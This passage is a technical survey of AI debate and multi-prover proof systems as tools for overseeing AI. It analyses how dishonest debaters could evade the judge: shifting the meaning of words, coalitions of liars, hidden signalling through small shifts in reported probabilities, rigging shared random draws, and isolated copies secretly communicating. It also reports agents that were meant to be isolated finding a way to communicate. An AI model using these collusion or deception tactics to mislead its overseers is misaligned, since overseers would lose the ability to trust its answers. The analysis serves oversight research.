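Barnes and colleagues set debates between two liars aside because honesty is still the best strategy if it beats every dishonest one. For two evenly matched debaters, the proof needs no assumption about how the judge decides between two liars. Suppose honesty beats every dishonest strategy more than half the time, and two honest debaters win equally often. Either debater can then secure at least half the wins by being honest, so at equilibrium each wins exactly half. If one debater sometimes lied at equilibrium, the other could win more than half by being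 honest, which is a contradiction.

The same reasoning works for n debaters who compete for a fixed prize, with an equal share of 1/n in place of a half. Suppose an honest debater expects exactly 1/n when everyone is honest and more than 1/n whenever anyone else lies, however the liars coordinate. Then every equilibrium is honest, and no coalition can profit by lying. If k debaters start lying together while the rest stay honest, each honest debater gets more than 1/n, so the coalition gets less than k/n in total. This extension beyond two debaters is simple arithmetic and does not come from the literature on AI debate.

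With one honest debater and seven liars, the honest one would need to win more than one debate in eight, not a majority, but it may not manage even that. In the table above, an equal share is zero and Alice gets −2 when the liars support each other, so the condition fails. The argument also applies only to optimal play, which training may not reach, and to debaters who want nothing except the prize.

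### Paying for the right answer

Another line of work relies on self-interest instead of an honest debater. Chen, McCauley and Singh (2015), in *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers*, study provers who would all lie for a higher payment. The provers agree on a strategy in advance and cannot communicate afterwards. The verifier questions them and pays them as a team. The protocol is a rational proof if every strategy that maximises the team's expected payment leads the verifier to the correct answer.

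Their simplest protocol handles any problem in NEXP, the class whose proofs may be exponentially long.

1. One prover answers "yes" or "no", and the verifier adopts the answer.
2. If the answer is "no", the team receives 1/2 and the protocol ends.
3. If the answer is "yes", the verifier questions two provers separately, as in the theorem MIP = NEXP. The team receives 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail.

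The provers can always pass when the answer is "yes", but at most a third of the time when it is "no".

| Correct answer | Expected payment for "yes" | Payment for "no" | Loss from answering wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| No | At most 1/3 | 1/2 | At least 1/6 |

The utility gap measures how much the provers lose by misleading the verifier. Formally, a protocol has an α(n)-utility gap if, on questions of length n, the best strategy earns over 1/α(n) more than any strategy that produces the wrong answer. Chen and colleagues keep all payments between −1 and 1, since otherwise a verifier could widen the gap by paying more. The gap matters because a prover who stands to lose almost nothing may not work out the answer. A large enough gap also outweighs outside incentives to lie. In this protocol, a team that would gain less than 1/6 from outside the protocol for a wrong answer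 still does better by telling the truth.

Chen and colleagues worked out exactly what such teams can establish. With a constant gap, they can establish the answer to any problem that a polynomial-time program can solve with a constant number of queries to a NEXP oracle, if it fixes all the queries before seeing any answers. If the gap may shrink polynomially with input length, the program may make polynomially many queries. If the gap may shrink exponentially, the teams can handle any problem that an exponential-time program can solve with queries to an NP oracle, again fixed in advance. Two provers and three rounds of messages are enough in every case, so a larger team adds no power.

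The verifier can also pay the provers separately. In *Non-Cooperative Rational Interactive Proofs*, Chen, McCauley and Singh imagine that Arthur hires Merlin to solve a problem and Megan to check the solution. Arthur wants Megan to gain by agreeing with Merlin when he is right and by contradicting him when he is wrong. A zero-sum contest between the two would not do this, because one of them has to win even if both are lying, so such contests must assume that at least one prover is honest.

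Suppose solving the problem requires answering ten hard questions, each of which may depend on earlier answers. Merlin states all ten answers and the final result. Arthur checks that the result follows from the answers, then picks one of the ten questions at random and pays two other provers to answer it. Merlin receives 1 if their answer matches his and 0 otherwise. If the other two answer correctly, a single false answer lowers Merlin's expected payment from 1 to 0.9.

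Separate payment helps because the questions depend on one another. A team might answer an early question wrongly to reach a later one that pays better, but provers paid only for their own question have no reason to. With a polynomial gap, separately paid provers can establish everything that a polynomial-time program can solve when it chooses each NEXP question after seeing the earlier answers. This includes everything a team can establish with the same gap. With constant or exponential gaps, teams and separately paid provers are equally powerful. Separate payment requires a new definition of the gap, which says that whenever the final answer is wrong, some prover who departed from the equilibrium must lose more than 1/α(n) in a part of the game that the provers actually reach.

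These theorems cover many provers, any or all of whom may be willing to lie, but they assume that the provers care only about payment, and the second set considers provers who change their strategies individually. If Merlin and the checkers secretly pooled their payments, they would again act as a team. The protocols also question provers separately, as in MIP = NEXP. Since the proof of that theorem does not relativise, the protocols do not carry over directly to a verifier who relies on human judgement.

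### When nobody knows who is on which side

In a hidden-role game, the honest players do not know who their allies are, while the liars know everyone's side. In the party game Mafia, for example, a few mafiosi hide among the villagers, who vote each day on whom to eliminate. *Hidden-Role Games* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the first general theory of such games and lists AI debate among the applications.

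Hidden-role games can be modelled with coordinated liars, whom a single player controls, or uncoordinated liars, who share an aim but act separately. In both models, the honest side commits to its strategy first and the liars respond. If the liars had to commit first, the honest players could agree on a passphrase the liars didn't know and identify one another at once. Debate protocols make a similar assumption, since their guarantees have to hold against opponents who know the rules and the honest strategy.

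The table shows how hard it is to calculate how well the honest side can do when the number of players is fixed and the liars are a minority. NP-hard and coNP-hard problems probably have no fast general solution. Σ₂ᵖ, the class of statements of the form "there exists x such that for all y", is believed to be harder still.

| Messages allowed | Coordinated liars | Uncoordinated liars |
|---|---|---|
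| Public and private | Polynomial time | coNP-hard |
| Public only | NP-hard | Σ₂ᵖ-hard |
| None | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

Coordination can only help the liars, but it makes the game easier to analyse because one adversary replaces several. The fast method starts by adding a mediator whom everyone knows to be honest. Honest players privately tell the mediator what they have seen, the mediator recommends a move to each player, and the honest players follow it. The liars can send false reports, but only ones that an honest player might have sent. The result is a two-player game between the mediator and the adversary, which a program can solve.

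Players without a mediator can simulate one using secure multi-party computation, a family of cryptographic methods that let them calculate something together without revealing their own information. This works only if more than half of the players are honest, so one honest debater among four liars could not do it.

Honest players can win far less often when they don't know who the liars are. Suppose five players each choose 0 or 1, one of them is a liar, and the honest side wins only if all five choices match. If everyone knew who the liar was, the others could secretly agree on a number and win half the time. With hidden roles and only public messages, they win one time in 16, because the liar hears every plan. If the roles are hidden but players can send private messages, they win one time in six. Carminati and colleagues also prove a worst case for any game with n players and a minority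 of k liars. Honest players who would be certain to win if the roles were public may win only once in "n choose k" games, which is once in ten with five players and two liars.

A single well-informed honest player can recover much of this loss. In the five-player version of the board game Avalon, which has two liars, Carminati and colleagues calculated that the honest side wins 30% of the time when both sides play optimally. Adding Merlin, an honest player who knows who the liars are, raises this to 67%, even though the liars can then also win by guessing who Merlin is.

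A secret can help the honest players even if its content is meaningless. Suppose two honest players and one liar vote to elect one of the three, and the honest side wins if an honest player is elected. If the honest players' role cards are identical, they win at most two-thirds of the time. If one honest card bears the letter A and the other B, they always win. The honest players announce their letters, the liar has to duplicate one of them or stay silent, and the honest players elect someone whose letter nobody else announced. A designer of AI debates could not easily use this trick, because dealing special cards to the honest debaters requires knowing who they are.

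Judged debate avoids much of the difficulty because the judge has to decide only whether a claim is true, not who is lying. An honest debater can defend the claim without identifying the other honest debaters. When consensus debate ends in a vote, it does not avoid this difficulty, and the hidden-role results apply more directly.

Engels and colleagues also had language models play Mafia, with five villagers and one mafioso. Models with higher general ability played both roles better, but the villagers' detection improved faster than the mafioso's deception. The researchers estimated that oversight of a system 400 points above its overseers on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess, would succeed 13.5% of the time in Mafia and 51.7% of the time in their debate game. They did not test games with several mafiosi, where coordination between liars would matter.

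### Honest debaters with another aim

Scoring rules and searches for liars are both meant to catch false answers. Holland and colleagues instead study a debater who wins with accurate statements but chooses them to serve a hidden aim as well. They write its total payoff as Φ + λΨ, where Φ is its success at the task, Ψ is its success at the hidden aim, and λ is the weight it gives that aim. In their example, a debater can prove that a bridge is unsafe by choosing evidence that also points to neglected maintenance, which the judge never asked about.

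Two debaters who share a hidden aim can both come out ahead by cooperating, even if their task payoffs always add up to zero. If both weight their hidden gains by the same λ, their total payoffs add up to λ times the sum of those gains. Making the scores zero-sum therefore does not make the debaters' total payoffs zero-sum.

Teammates could signal to each other through small shifts in the probabilities they report. Holland and colleagues calculate how much these shifts affect a debater's chance of winning and how much information they disclose. A small enough shift Δ keeps the chance of winning within about 1.4 percentage points of what the underlying computation gives. The information disclosed over T rounds grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until it levels off. In the case where errors spread least, the shift has to stay below 1/2,400, so by this measure a substantial disclosure takes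 on the order of six million rounds. Ordinary language may be a faster channel, since a debater can choose among many true sentences at every turn.

As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the opponent challenge the average error over the last W rounds as well as the error in a single round. An unbiased debater defending a correct claim then still wins at least 60% of the time, while one with a large enough constant bias wins at most once in 150 debates. With a window of at least 256 rounds, this catches constant biases that would previously have gone unpunished, but the judge has to examine more rounds. Holland and colleagues do not claim that it keeps hidden information out of the transcript. Debaters who agreed beforehand to alternate the direction of their shifts could cancel them out in the average and still read each other's signals.

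## Cross-examination of independent copies

In the human debates that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran, dishonest debaters got around the rule that a debate continues on one disputed claim at a time. They used ambiguous words and chose the meaning depending on which step of their argument was attacked. The remedy was to cross-examine isolated copies of the debater, which also greatly extends the range of questions debate can decide.

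### Words that change their meaning

One debate was about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside it, floating in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but that doesn't show that the total displacement has risen. If it means the ice and the air together, a rise in displacement would make the tub overflow, but there is no rise. The debater used whichever meaning suited the step being challenged. This resembles the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

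The honest debater could point out the switch, but had very little space to do so, and the explanation did not reliably work. The judge could not simply penalise vagueness either, because the honest debater's short statements were also vague.

Counting primes is a simpler example of the same trick. Suppose Alice claims there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). She splits her total into three primes "between 0 and 5" and two "between 5 and 10". These add up to five, so the judge finds no error in the sum. Alice lists 2, 3 and 5 if Bob disputes the lower range, and 5 and 7 if he disputes the upper one. She has counted 5 twice, but the debate continues on only one range, and either list looks right on its own.

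### Questioning a saved copy

Under the new rules, Bob can question a copy of Alice saved when she made her claim. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) explains that the copy does not know which branch of the argument the debate went on to examine. It therefore can't choose the meaning of the claim that suits that branch.

The question and the answer may each be up to 200 characters long. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes none of the judge's time unless Bob quotes it. He can ask a moderate number of times, perhaps ten, and show the judge whichever answer he likes.

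In Barnes and colleagues' example, the honest debater asks what "between 5 and 10" means in terms of the signs <, > and =. The copy answers that it means greater than 5 and at most 10. That puts 5 in the lower range only, so the upper range contains one prime and Alice's count of two is false. Her argument would also have failed if the copy had given any other answer.

| Where the copy puts the number 5 | Primes in the lower range (Alice claimed 3) | Primes in the upper range (Alice claimed 2) | What Bob attacks |
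|---|---|---|---|
| Lower range only | 2, 3, 5 | 7 | The upper count |
| Upper range only | 2, 3 | 5, 7 | The lower count |
| Both ranges | 2, 3, 5 | 5, 7 | The addition, because the ranges overlap |
| Neither range | 2, 3 | 7 | Either count |

Bob hears the answer before he decides what to attack. If Alice later changes her meaning, he shows the judge what her copy said. A copy might also refuse to answer, perhaps objecting that the question is badly framed. Bob can then quote the refusal, which makes it hard for Alice to rely on the claim later.

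Barnes and colleagues found the method promising in several of their physics examples, but they did not measure how much it improved judges' accuracy. They thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat it.

### From PSPACE to NEXP

Ambiguity also helps explain why ordinary debate cannot go beyond PSPACE. The halving argument requires Alice to state what a computer's memory contains halfway through a computation. If the memory is exponentially large, its contents are longer than the whole debate, so she can only describe them loosely.

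After two rounds, the debaters have only loose descriptions of the start, middle and end of the disputed stretch. Exponentially many exact versions of the middle may fit some version of the start, and exponentially many may fit some version of the end, although none fits both. Alice can then defend either half by choosing a suitable version, and Bob cannot find the faulty half with a polynomial number of questions.

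Cross-examination lets Bob ask copies of Alice, saved at the beginning, for any single bit of the memory at any step. Her answers to all possible questions form an exponentially large table that nobody has to write down. If her final result is wrong, some row of the table does not follow from the row before it. Bob steers the halving towards that row until only one step and the few bits involved in it are in dispute. If Alice gives the bits in the table, the judge can see that the step is wrong. If she changes one, Bob asks several of the saved copies for that bit and shows the judge that their answers contradict hers.

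Suppose five countries form a ring, and Alice claims that two colours are enough to give neighbouring countries different colours. She is wrong because five is odd. Her copies would answer red, blue, red, blue and red for countries 1 to 5. Bob names countries 5 and 1, which are neighbours. The judge asks one copy about country 5 and another about country 1, and both say red.

The same questions work for colouring a map of 2ⁿ countries with three colours, a problem as hard as any in NEXP. Bob only has to name two countries, using n bits for each. Alice's copies can all report a valid colouring if one exists, and Bob will find no clash, but if none exists, every colouring has a clash somewhere.

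Alice can't avoid being caught by having her copies answer at random. If each copy says red 60% of the time and blue otherwise, ten copies will all agree less than 1% of the time, so Bob can almost always show the judge a contradiction. If each copy gives the same answer 99% of the time, Alice has nearly committed to a fixed colouring, so Bob can pick two neighbours whose usual colours clash. The judge will hear both usual colours about 98% of the time.

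The method works because Bob knows the table. A judge who picked a border at random would find the clash once in five attempts in a ring of five countries, but would need about a million attempts in a ring of 1,000,001. Cooperating provers can reach the same class by the theorem MIP = NEXP, but its proof does not relativise.

### What the argument assumes

The step to NEXP is an argument about two debaters. It makes several assumptions:

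- A copy's answers do not depend on anything that happened after Alice made the statement, including questions put to other copies.
- Each debater can predict how the other's copies will answer, or at least how often they will give each answer.
- The debaters have unlimited computing power, so they can handle exponentially large objects and find the flaws in them.
- At least one debater is honest, and the judge can recognise a contradiction when shown one.

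Barnes and colleagues justify prediction by making the two debaters copies of each other, so that each knows everything the other knows. This shared knowledge is plausible at the start of a debate, but a debater may then spend its effort on its own case instead of working out what its opponent would say. The justification fails if one honest debater faces four liars built from four different models.

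Sometimes Bob can find a clash without predicting the colouring. In a ring of 1,000,001 countries with two colours, he can ask for the colours of country 1 and a country halfway round. If the colours alternated, the first answer would determine the second, so he can work out which of the two stretches between them has an odd number of clashes. By repeatedly halving that stretch, he can find a clash in about twenty rounds. Maps in general have no such shortcut, and if Bob can't predict the colouring, he may need exponentially many questions.

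Unlimited computing power is the least realistic of these assumptions. Because of obfuscated arguments, Barnes and Christiano concluded that debaters limited to polynomial time can be trusted only on problems in MA. MA is like NP, except that the program checking the proof may use random numbers and occasionally make a mistake.

### Writing out the whole computation

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* avoids exponentially large objects by considering only computations that the debaters can finish. Suppose that a program settles a yes-or-no question in T steps and may consult the oracle, which stands for human judgement, along the way. As Brown-Cohen and colleagues define cross-examination, it also lets the verifier read only selected parts of the transcript. Their protocol has three steps:

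1. A, who argues for "yes", writes out every step of the computation.
2. B, who argues for "no", names a step that A got wrong and the earlier entries on which it depends.
3. The verifier reads those entries and checks that one step. A wins if it is correct, and B wins if it is not.

The theorem guarantees that the honest debater always wins. If the correct answer is "yes", A writes a true record, which passes the check wherever B points. If the correct answer is "no", any record that ends in "yes" contains a wrong step, and B can find one by running the computation.

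The theorem also limits three costs. The table ignores constant factors, and l stands for the length of a question to the oracle.

| Cost | Growth | Increase when T rises from a million to a billion |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater's time | T log T | About 1,500 times |
| Verifier's time | l log T | About 1.5 times |
| Verifier's questions to the oracle | Constant | None |

The verifier asks the oracle at most one question per debate, because it checks only one step. Without cross-examination, the debaters halve the computation and the verifier's time grows with S log T, where S is the amount of memory used. Cross-examination removes the dependence on memory, which matters when a model has to keep track of a long document.

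In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply nearly the same procedure to a circuit of simple logic gates. They also call it cross-examination, although nobody questions a copy. For a circuit of 1,048,576 gates, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which gate Bob disputes and three more for that gate's two inputs and its output. In general, for a circuit of N gates, the judge reads at most log₂ N + 3 bits.

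The 2023 protocol does not need copies either, because A has to finish the record before B replies and so cannot adapt it to B's challenge. This makes the protocol easy to extend to more debaters. Every debater who argues for "yes" writes a record, and every debater who argues for "no" names one step in each record. The judge checks all the named steps and accepts "yes" if there is at least one record whose named steps all pass.

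One honest debater on the correct side is then enough. If the answer is "yes", the honest debater's record survives every challenge. If the answer is "no", the honest debater finds an error in every record. This holds however the liars coordinate, even if some of them join the honest debater's side and argue badly. With five debaters, the judge checks at most six steps, a maximum reached when they split two against three. The published theorem covers only two debaters, but its proof extends directly to more, as long as the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question and the honest debater has the resources to read every record.

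### Agreeing beforehand and talking during the debate

Copies are still needed when a statement's meaning is in dispute or when the object under discussion is too large to write down. In those cases, how the liars coordinate matters a great deal.

Suppose Alice's copies, or several liars, agree on all their answers before the debate. In the ring of five, they might choose red, blue, red, blue and red. This doesn't help them if Bob knows what they agreed, because the clash must then be between countries 5 and 1, which are both red. Agreeing in advance therefore commits them to their answers, which is what cross-examination is meant to do.

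The argument fails if the copies can communicate privately during the debate. If the copy asked about country 1 learns that another copy has just said red for country 5, it can say blue. The two copies can do this for any border Bob names. In a small ring, the judge could eventually catch them by asking about every country, but in a map with exponentially many countries, the copies only have to stay consistent with the few answers they have already given and never need a complete colouring.

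Liars can also gain from a secret prior agreement. Suppose they could place the only clash on any of a million borders and chose the border at random before the debate. Their answers would then agree, but Bob could not predict them. If the map offered no shortcut for finding the clash, a guess at the border would be right only one time in a million. The copies therefore need to be isolated from one another, and the honest debater needs to know any random choices they share.

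Brown-Cohen and colleagues need isolation for another reason when people do not always give the same judgement. In their protocol for this case, A states the probability that a step comes out as 1, and the debaters then draw the outcome jointly at random. Each side supplies a random number between 0 and 1, and the result is the fractional part of their sum. If A has stated a probability of 0.75, the outcome is 1 when the result is at most 0.75. The draw is fair if at least one side chooses its number at random and the other side's number does not depend on it. A liar who learned that the honest number was 0.3 could answer 0.6, which makes the result 0.9 and the outcome 0, and could do this at every step. With isolation, the protocol accepts a correct "yes" at least 60% of the time and an incorrect one at most 40%.

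Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to get independent answers from a language model: running several copies, or asking the same model again after removing the earlier debate from its context. Both prevent a copy from reading the other answers in the transcript, but neither blocks other ways of communicating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside inquiry into an incident at OpenAI, reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents found a way to communicate.

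A coalition can exploit ambiguity even without communicating. Suppose one liar claims there are three primes between 0 and 5, including 5, and a partner claims there are two primes between 5 and 10, also including 5. Together they count 5 twice and reach a total of five. Holding each liar to its own part of the argument would not be enough to prevent this, because each liar's copies answer consistently. The judge can instead hold the whole side to one meaning, so that a difference between partners counts as a contradiction, or require each liar to defend the whole total alone.

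Each side needs a limit on its total number of questions, as well as on its number of words. Suppose an honest debater accidentally gives an inconsistent answer to 2% of questions, and the questioner can show the judge the worst answer. If a single liar asks ten questions, the debater will give at least one inconsistent answer about 18% of the time. If four liars each ask ten, this rises to about 55%.

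### Teams of two

For human debaters, Barnes and colleagues proposed two substitutes for copies. In one, a debater who hears an unexpected answer can take the debate back to the round in question. The opponent then commits to a meaning, and they play on from there. This relies on good faith, since a debater who is losing could keep sending the debate back. The other substitute uses teams of two, here Alice with Anna and Bob with Ben:

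1. Anna and Ben leave the room. Alice and Bob debate, and write notes about what they mean that both of them can read but the judge cannot.
2. In round 5, Bob asks Alice about something she said in round 2. He suspects that her answer depends on what has happened since, and challenges it.
3. Anna reads the debate and the notes up to the statement in round 2, and answers the same question.
4. Ben reads the whole debate so far and both answers, and guesses which one is Anna's. If he is right, Bob's team wins.

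If Alice has kept to her original meaning, her answer and Anna's should look alike, and Ben can only guess. If she has changed it to escape an argument, her answer should differ from Anna's in a way that Bob can predict and Ben can recognise. Barnes and colleagues expected this untested method to have problems.

Readers found several problems in the comments. A pure guess is right half the time, so any team that expects to win less than half the time should make a challenge, even if a wrong guess loses the debate. A liar with a 10% chance of persuading the judge could raise it to 50% by challenging an honest answer. One reader called this a fatal flaw and argued that a baseless challenge should have only a tiny chance of success. A challenge also lets Ben read the whole debate, so Bob could make one just to pass him information. If the rules allowed only one challenge in each debate, a dishonest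 team could use it up early.

The same reader suggested yes-or-no questions. Alice and Anna would both answer, and Bob's team would win if their answers differed, so Ben would not have to guess. But Alice and Anna could agree beforehand to say "yes" to everything. To prevent this, the judge could negate one partner's question, asking Alice whether an animal is a dog and Anna whether it is not a dog. Consistent partners would then have to give opposite answers, but this works only if they can't tell which version they have received.

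Bob can also choose a question to which "yes" would hurt Alice. In the prime-counting debate, he could ask whether the range from 5 to 10 leaves out 5. If Alice and Anna say "yes", they have conceded that Alice's upper count is false. A dishonest questioner could also ask something so obscure that two honest partners might well disagree. Yes-or-no questions also expose less dishonesty than open-ended ones. If Alice is supposed to have a particular word in mind, she can keep switching to another word that fits all her previous answers. A yes-or-no question might not expose this, but asking Anna to name the word from Alice's notes would.

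### A game without an equilibrium

Barnes and colleagues also worried that cross-examination rewards a dishonest debater for being unpredictable to its opponent while staying consistent with its own copies. If the opponent is also a copy, these aims conflict, and they suspected that the resulting game has no equilibrium.

They illustrate this with a game of rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies of one another. Teammates must play the same move or their team loses, and they cannot coordinate in secret from the other team. To complete the rules, suppose the game is a draw if both teams fail to match.

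If one team plans to play rock, the other can predict this and play paper. The first team would then do better with scissors, the second with rock, and so on without end. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, a player escapes this cycle by choosing at random, but here teammates who choose at random independently will sometimes fail to match.

Random play can't give a team a safe strategy in this game. Suppose a team faces three opponents in turn, who always play rock, paper and scissors respectively. When the teammates match, they beat one opponent, lose to another and draw with the third. When they don't match, they lose to all three. Any chance of a mismatch therefore makes them lose more often than they win, averaged over the three opponents. If they never mismatch, they must always play the same move, and one of the opponents beats it every time. Either way, the other team has a reply that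 wins more often than it loses. Since this is true of both teams, no pair of strategies is stable when teammates can change their moves together.

The game does have an ordinary Nash equilibrium, in which all four players choose at random. No player can gain by changing alone, because the chance of matching a random teammate is always one in three. But if both members of a team switch to rock, they win seven times out of nine and lose once. Their opponents can then switch to paper and win every time. Barnes and colleagues' suspicion is therefore correct for teams that change strategy together, as copies of one model would when training changes the model.

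The equilibrium would return if teammates could privately agree on a random move before the game, because they would always match and their opponents could not predict them. Dishonest copies could use the same kind of secret to hide a clash from Bob. Without such a secret, if Bob can predict the copies' answers, he can win against any table they choose without being unpredictable himself. If he can't predict their answers, his best guess depends on where they put the clash, and the best place to put it depends on his guess. Training may then keep changing both sides without settling, but UK AISI's safety case depends on it settling near an equilibrium.

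## Competing teams of provers in complexity theory

Cross-examination depends on whether teammates can talk during the debate and whether their opponent knows what they agreed beforehand. Complexity theorists have studied both conditions since the late 1980s, usually with computationally unbounded provers and a polynomial-time judge. A few of their theorems cover teams of provers on both sides, whereas the theorems about AI debate do not.

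### Provers who cannot compare answers

Even if every prover wants the same claim accepted, true or not, and nobody argues against them, the verifier can still catch them by asking them related questions separately. Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved in 1990 that a verifier can check any problem in NEXP this way (the theorem MIP = NEXP). The provers may agree on a complete strategy beforehand, but they must not communicate once the questions begin (Asadi, Hasegawa and Le Gall, 2026, *Multi-Prover Interactive Proof Systems with Leakage*). Two provers who each answer one question are enough, so adding more provers does not let the verifier check more problems.

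If the provers can talk freely, they can share their questions and agree on consistent answers. A single prover who received all the questions could do the same, so the verifier can decide only problems in PSPACE, by the theorem IP = PSPACE. With a fixed number of rounds, the class shrinks much further, to AM, a randomised version of NP.

Asadi and his co-authors studied provers who can communicate a limited amount. They proved that the provers can leak any fixed polynomial number of bits to one another without reducing the set of problems the verifier can check, if the verifier's questions are long enough. In their protocol, the verifier runs many copies of a test at once and accepts only if the provers pass them all. The chance that dishonest provers who don't communicate pass every copy shrinks exponentially with the number of copies.

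Exchanging ℓ bits can multiply the chance that cheating provers pass by at most 2^ℓ, because provers who can't communicate could guess the ℓ bits in advance and would be right one time in 2^ℓ. For example, if they would pass with probability at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰ without communicating, exchanging 60 bits raises this to at most 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. But if they can exchange more bits than the questions contain, each prover can forward its whole question.

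The verifier can therefore tolerate any amount of prior agreement and a limited amount of private communication, even if every prover is dishonest. However, these protocols build on the proof of MIP = NEXP, which does not relativise.

### Replacing separation with competition

In *The need to relativise in debate* (2025), Irving and Marshall compare cooperating provers with competing ones. The largest class they consider is RE, which contains every problem in which a computer can confirm a "yes" answer if there is no limit on how long it runs. One such problem is deciding whether a given program ever stops (the halting problem), which no program can do in every case.

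| Class | Provers needed if the proof need not relativise | Provers needed if it must relativise |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | One, possibly dishonest | Two competing provers |
| NEXP | Two, possibly colluding, who cannot communicate | Two competing provers who can question isolated copies of each other |
| RE | Two, possibly colluding, who share quantum entanglement | Two competing provers who can point into a table of unlimited size |

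None of the proofs in the middle column relativises. Relative to a random oracle, one prover can no longer establish everything in PSPACE, and two separated provers can no longer establish everything in NEXP.

For RE, one prover commits to a table with unlimited rows and columns. The table might have a row for each step of a computation and a column for each memory cell. The address of a table cell could be too long for the judge to read, so the provers exchange pointers to cells and can move a pointer to a neighbouring cell with a step the other side can check. The judge's work stays polynomial however much work the provers do beforehand. Irving and Marshall do not propose this as a practical method, since no real computer has unlimited memory.

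The middle column allows every prover to lie, while the right-hand column assumes two provers with opposed goals who play optimally. In the PSPACE row, all moves are public, so a coalition can replace one competing prover by the merging argument. In the NEXP row, the copies under cross-examination must also stay isolated.

Irving and Marshall treat relativisation as a rule of thumb for verifiers who resemble people. If the verifier is a program whose code everyone can inspect, competition may be unnecessary.

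### When the judge can keep secrets

Open debates, in which both sides see every move, can decide the problems in PSPACE under a wide range of rules. *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (Feigenbaum, 1998) surveys several variations. Debates decide the same class of problems if one debater only tosses coins, or if the judge tosses on the order of log n coins and reads only a constant number of bits of a specially encoded transcript.

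Letting the judge keep secrets changes the class of problems these games can decide. In a refereed game, two competing provers talk to the judge separately, and the judge decides how much of one conversation to reveal to the other prover. With polynomially many rounds, refereed games decide exactly the problems in EXP, the class solvable in exponential time (written RG = EXP). EXP contains PSPACE and is contained in NEXP.

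Gutoski and Wu (2010), in *Parallel approximation of min-max problems*, credit different researchers with the two halves of the proof that refereed games can settle exactly the problems in EXP. Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel supplied the upper limit. Their method solves a two-player zero-sum game in time polynomial in the size of its tree of possible plays, provided each player remembers everything it has seen. A game with polynomially many moves has an exponentially large tree, so the method solves it in exponential time. Feige and Kilian proved the converse, that refereed games can settle every problem in EXP. The upper limit holds with any oracle, but the converse is known only without one.

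The number of rounds also affects which problems the judge can decide. If the judge asks each prover one question, sending both at once, it can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. For any larger fixed number of messages, the exact class of problems was unknown when Gutoski and Wu wrote. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), which presents a new protocol for AI debate, mentions Feige and Kilian's private conversations as a separate model of argument.

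A coalition whose members share everything they hear counts as one prover in a refereed game. If its members cannot communicate, the coalition resembles a single prover with what game theorists call imperfect recall, because the member who answers one question does not know what another member was asked. *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes* (Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor, 1995) examines how imperfect recall affects which problems can be decided using competing provers.

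Their results give lower and upper limits on the problems that two competing teams can settle when team members cannot talk to each other. The teams can settle at least every problem in EXP^NP, the class of problems that an exponential-time program can solve with an NP oracle. This class includes all of NEXP because the questions to the oracle may be exponentially long. The rational proofs of Chen and colleagues, which pay provers for right answers, cannot settle any problem outside EXP^NP, even when the utility gap is exponentially small.

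The upper limit is the second level of the exponential hierarchy. It contains problems of the form "there exists x such that for all y", where x and y may be exponentially long. Nobody has determined exactly where the reach lies between the lower and upper limits.

These theorems concern what the judge can learn when both sides are teams, and a silent honest team can lose information just as a silent dishonest one can. The results therefore do not show how a lone honest debater would fare against a coalition.

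### Reading the opponent's briefing book

*Alternation in Interaction* (Kiwi, Lund and colleagues, 1995) contains some of the most detailed results about competing teams. It describes a voter who talks privately with a Republican and a Democrat and does not know which to trust. The Republican has stolen the Democrat's briefing book and so knows how the Democrat will answer every question. The theft can help the voter, because the Republican can report what is in the book.

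Their general model allows any fixed number k of provers, under these rules:

- The provers alternate between a team arguing for "yes" and a team arguing for "no".
- They fix their strategies in a set order, and each knows the strategies fixed before its own.
- Each strategy is deterministic, meaning that it gives one definite answer to every possible question.
- The verifier asks each prover one question, and no prover sees another's question or answer.
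- The verifier tosses on the order of log n coins, and the length of each answer does not grow with n.

The verifier must reach the right verdict at least two-thirds of the time. It does not know which team is honest.

Suppose there are two provers. Alice argues for "yes" and commits first, so Bob has her briefing book. Kiwi and colleagues start with a test for two cooperating provers, who would each answer one question from a pair. Alice claims that two such provers could pass. The judge needs both answers, but if Alice saw both questions, she could fit one answer to the other. The protocol avoids this as follows:

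1. The judge draws a pair of questions from the original test.
2. The judge picks one of them at random and asks Alice how the cooperating prover would answer it.
3. The judge shows Bob both questions and asks what Alice would say to each. Bob does not know which one she received.
4. If Bob's report contradicts the answer that Alice actually gave, Alice wins.
5. Otherwise, the judge applies the original test to the two answers in Bob's report. Alice wins if they pass, and Bob wins if they fail.

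The rings of countries used to illustrate cross-examination also illustrate this. Alice claims that two colours are enough, and her book lists one colour for each country. The original test compares the colours listed for two neighbouring countries and passes if they differ.

In a ring of four countries, the claim is true, and Alice's book might list the colours red, blue, red, blue. If the judge draws countries 1 and 2, Bob can win only by reporting the same colour for both, so he has to misreport at least one. Half the time, Alice was asked about that country, and the judge catches him.

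In the ring of five, the claim is false, and Bob reports Alice's book truthfully. If only one of the five borders has a clash, this simple test would accept the false claim four times out of five. The theorem uses much better tests, built by Feige and Kilian, which silent cheats pass with probability at most ε, for any small constant ε.

Even with those tests, Bob can defeat a true claim half the time. To reduce his chances, the judge draws m pairs and asks Alice one question from each. Bob sees all the pairs and has to report what she would say to each of the 2^m possible selections of questions. He has to cover them all because a dishonest Alice might let her answer to one question depend on which others she received.

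Alice wins if Bob misreports the selection she received. She also wins if her answer to one question and her reported answer to its partner from another selection would pass the original test. If Alice is honest, all such pairs of answers pass, so Bob must lie about every selection except one. He avoids losing only if the exception is the selection Alice received.

| Pairs of questions (m) | Selections Bob must report | Bob's chance of defeating a true claim | Upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes |
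|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 in 2 | ε |
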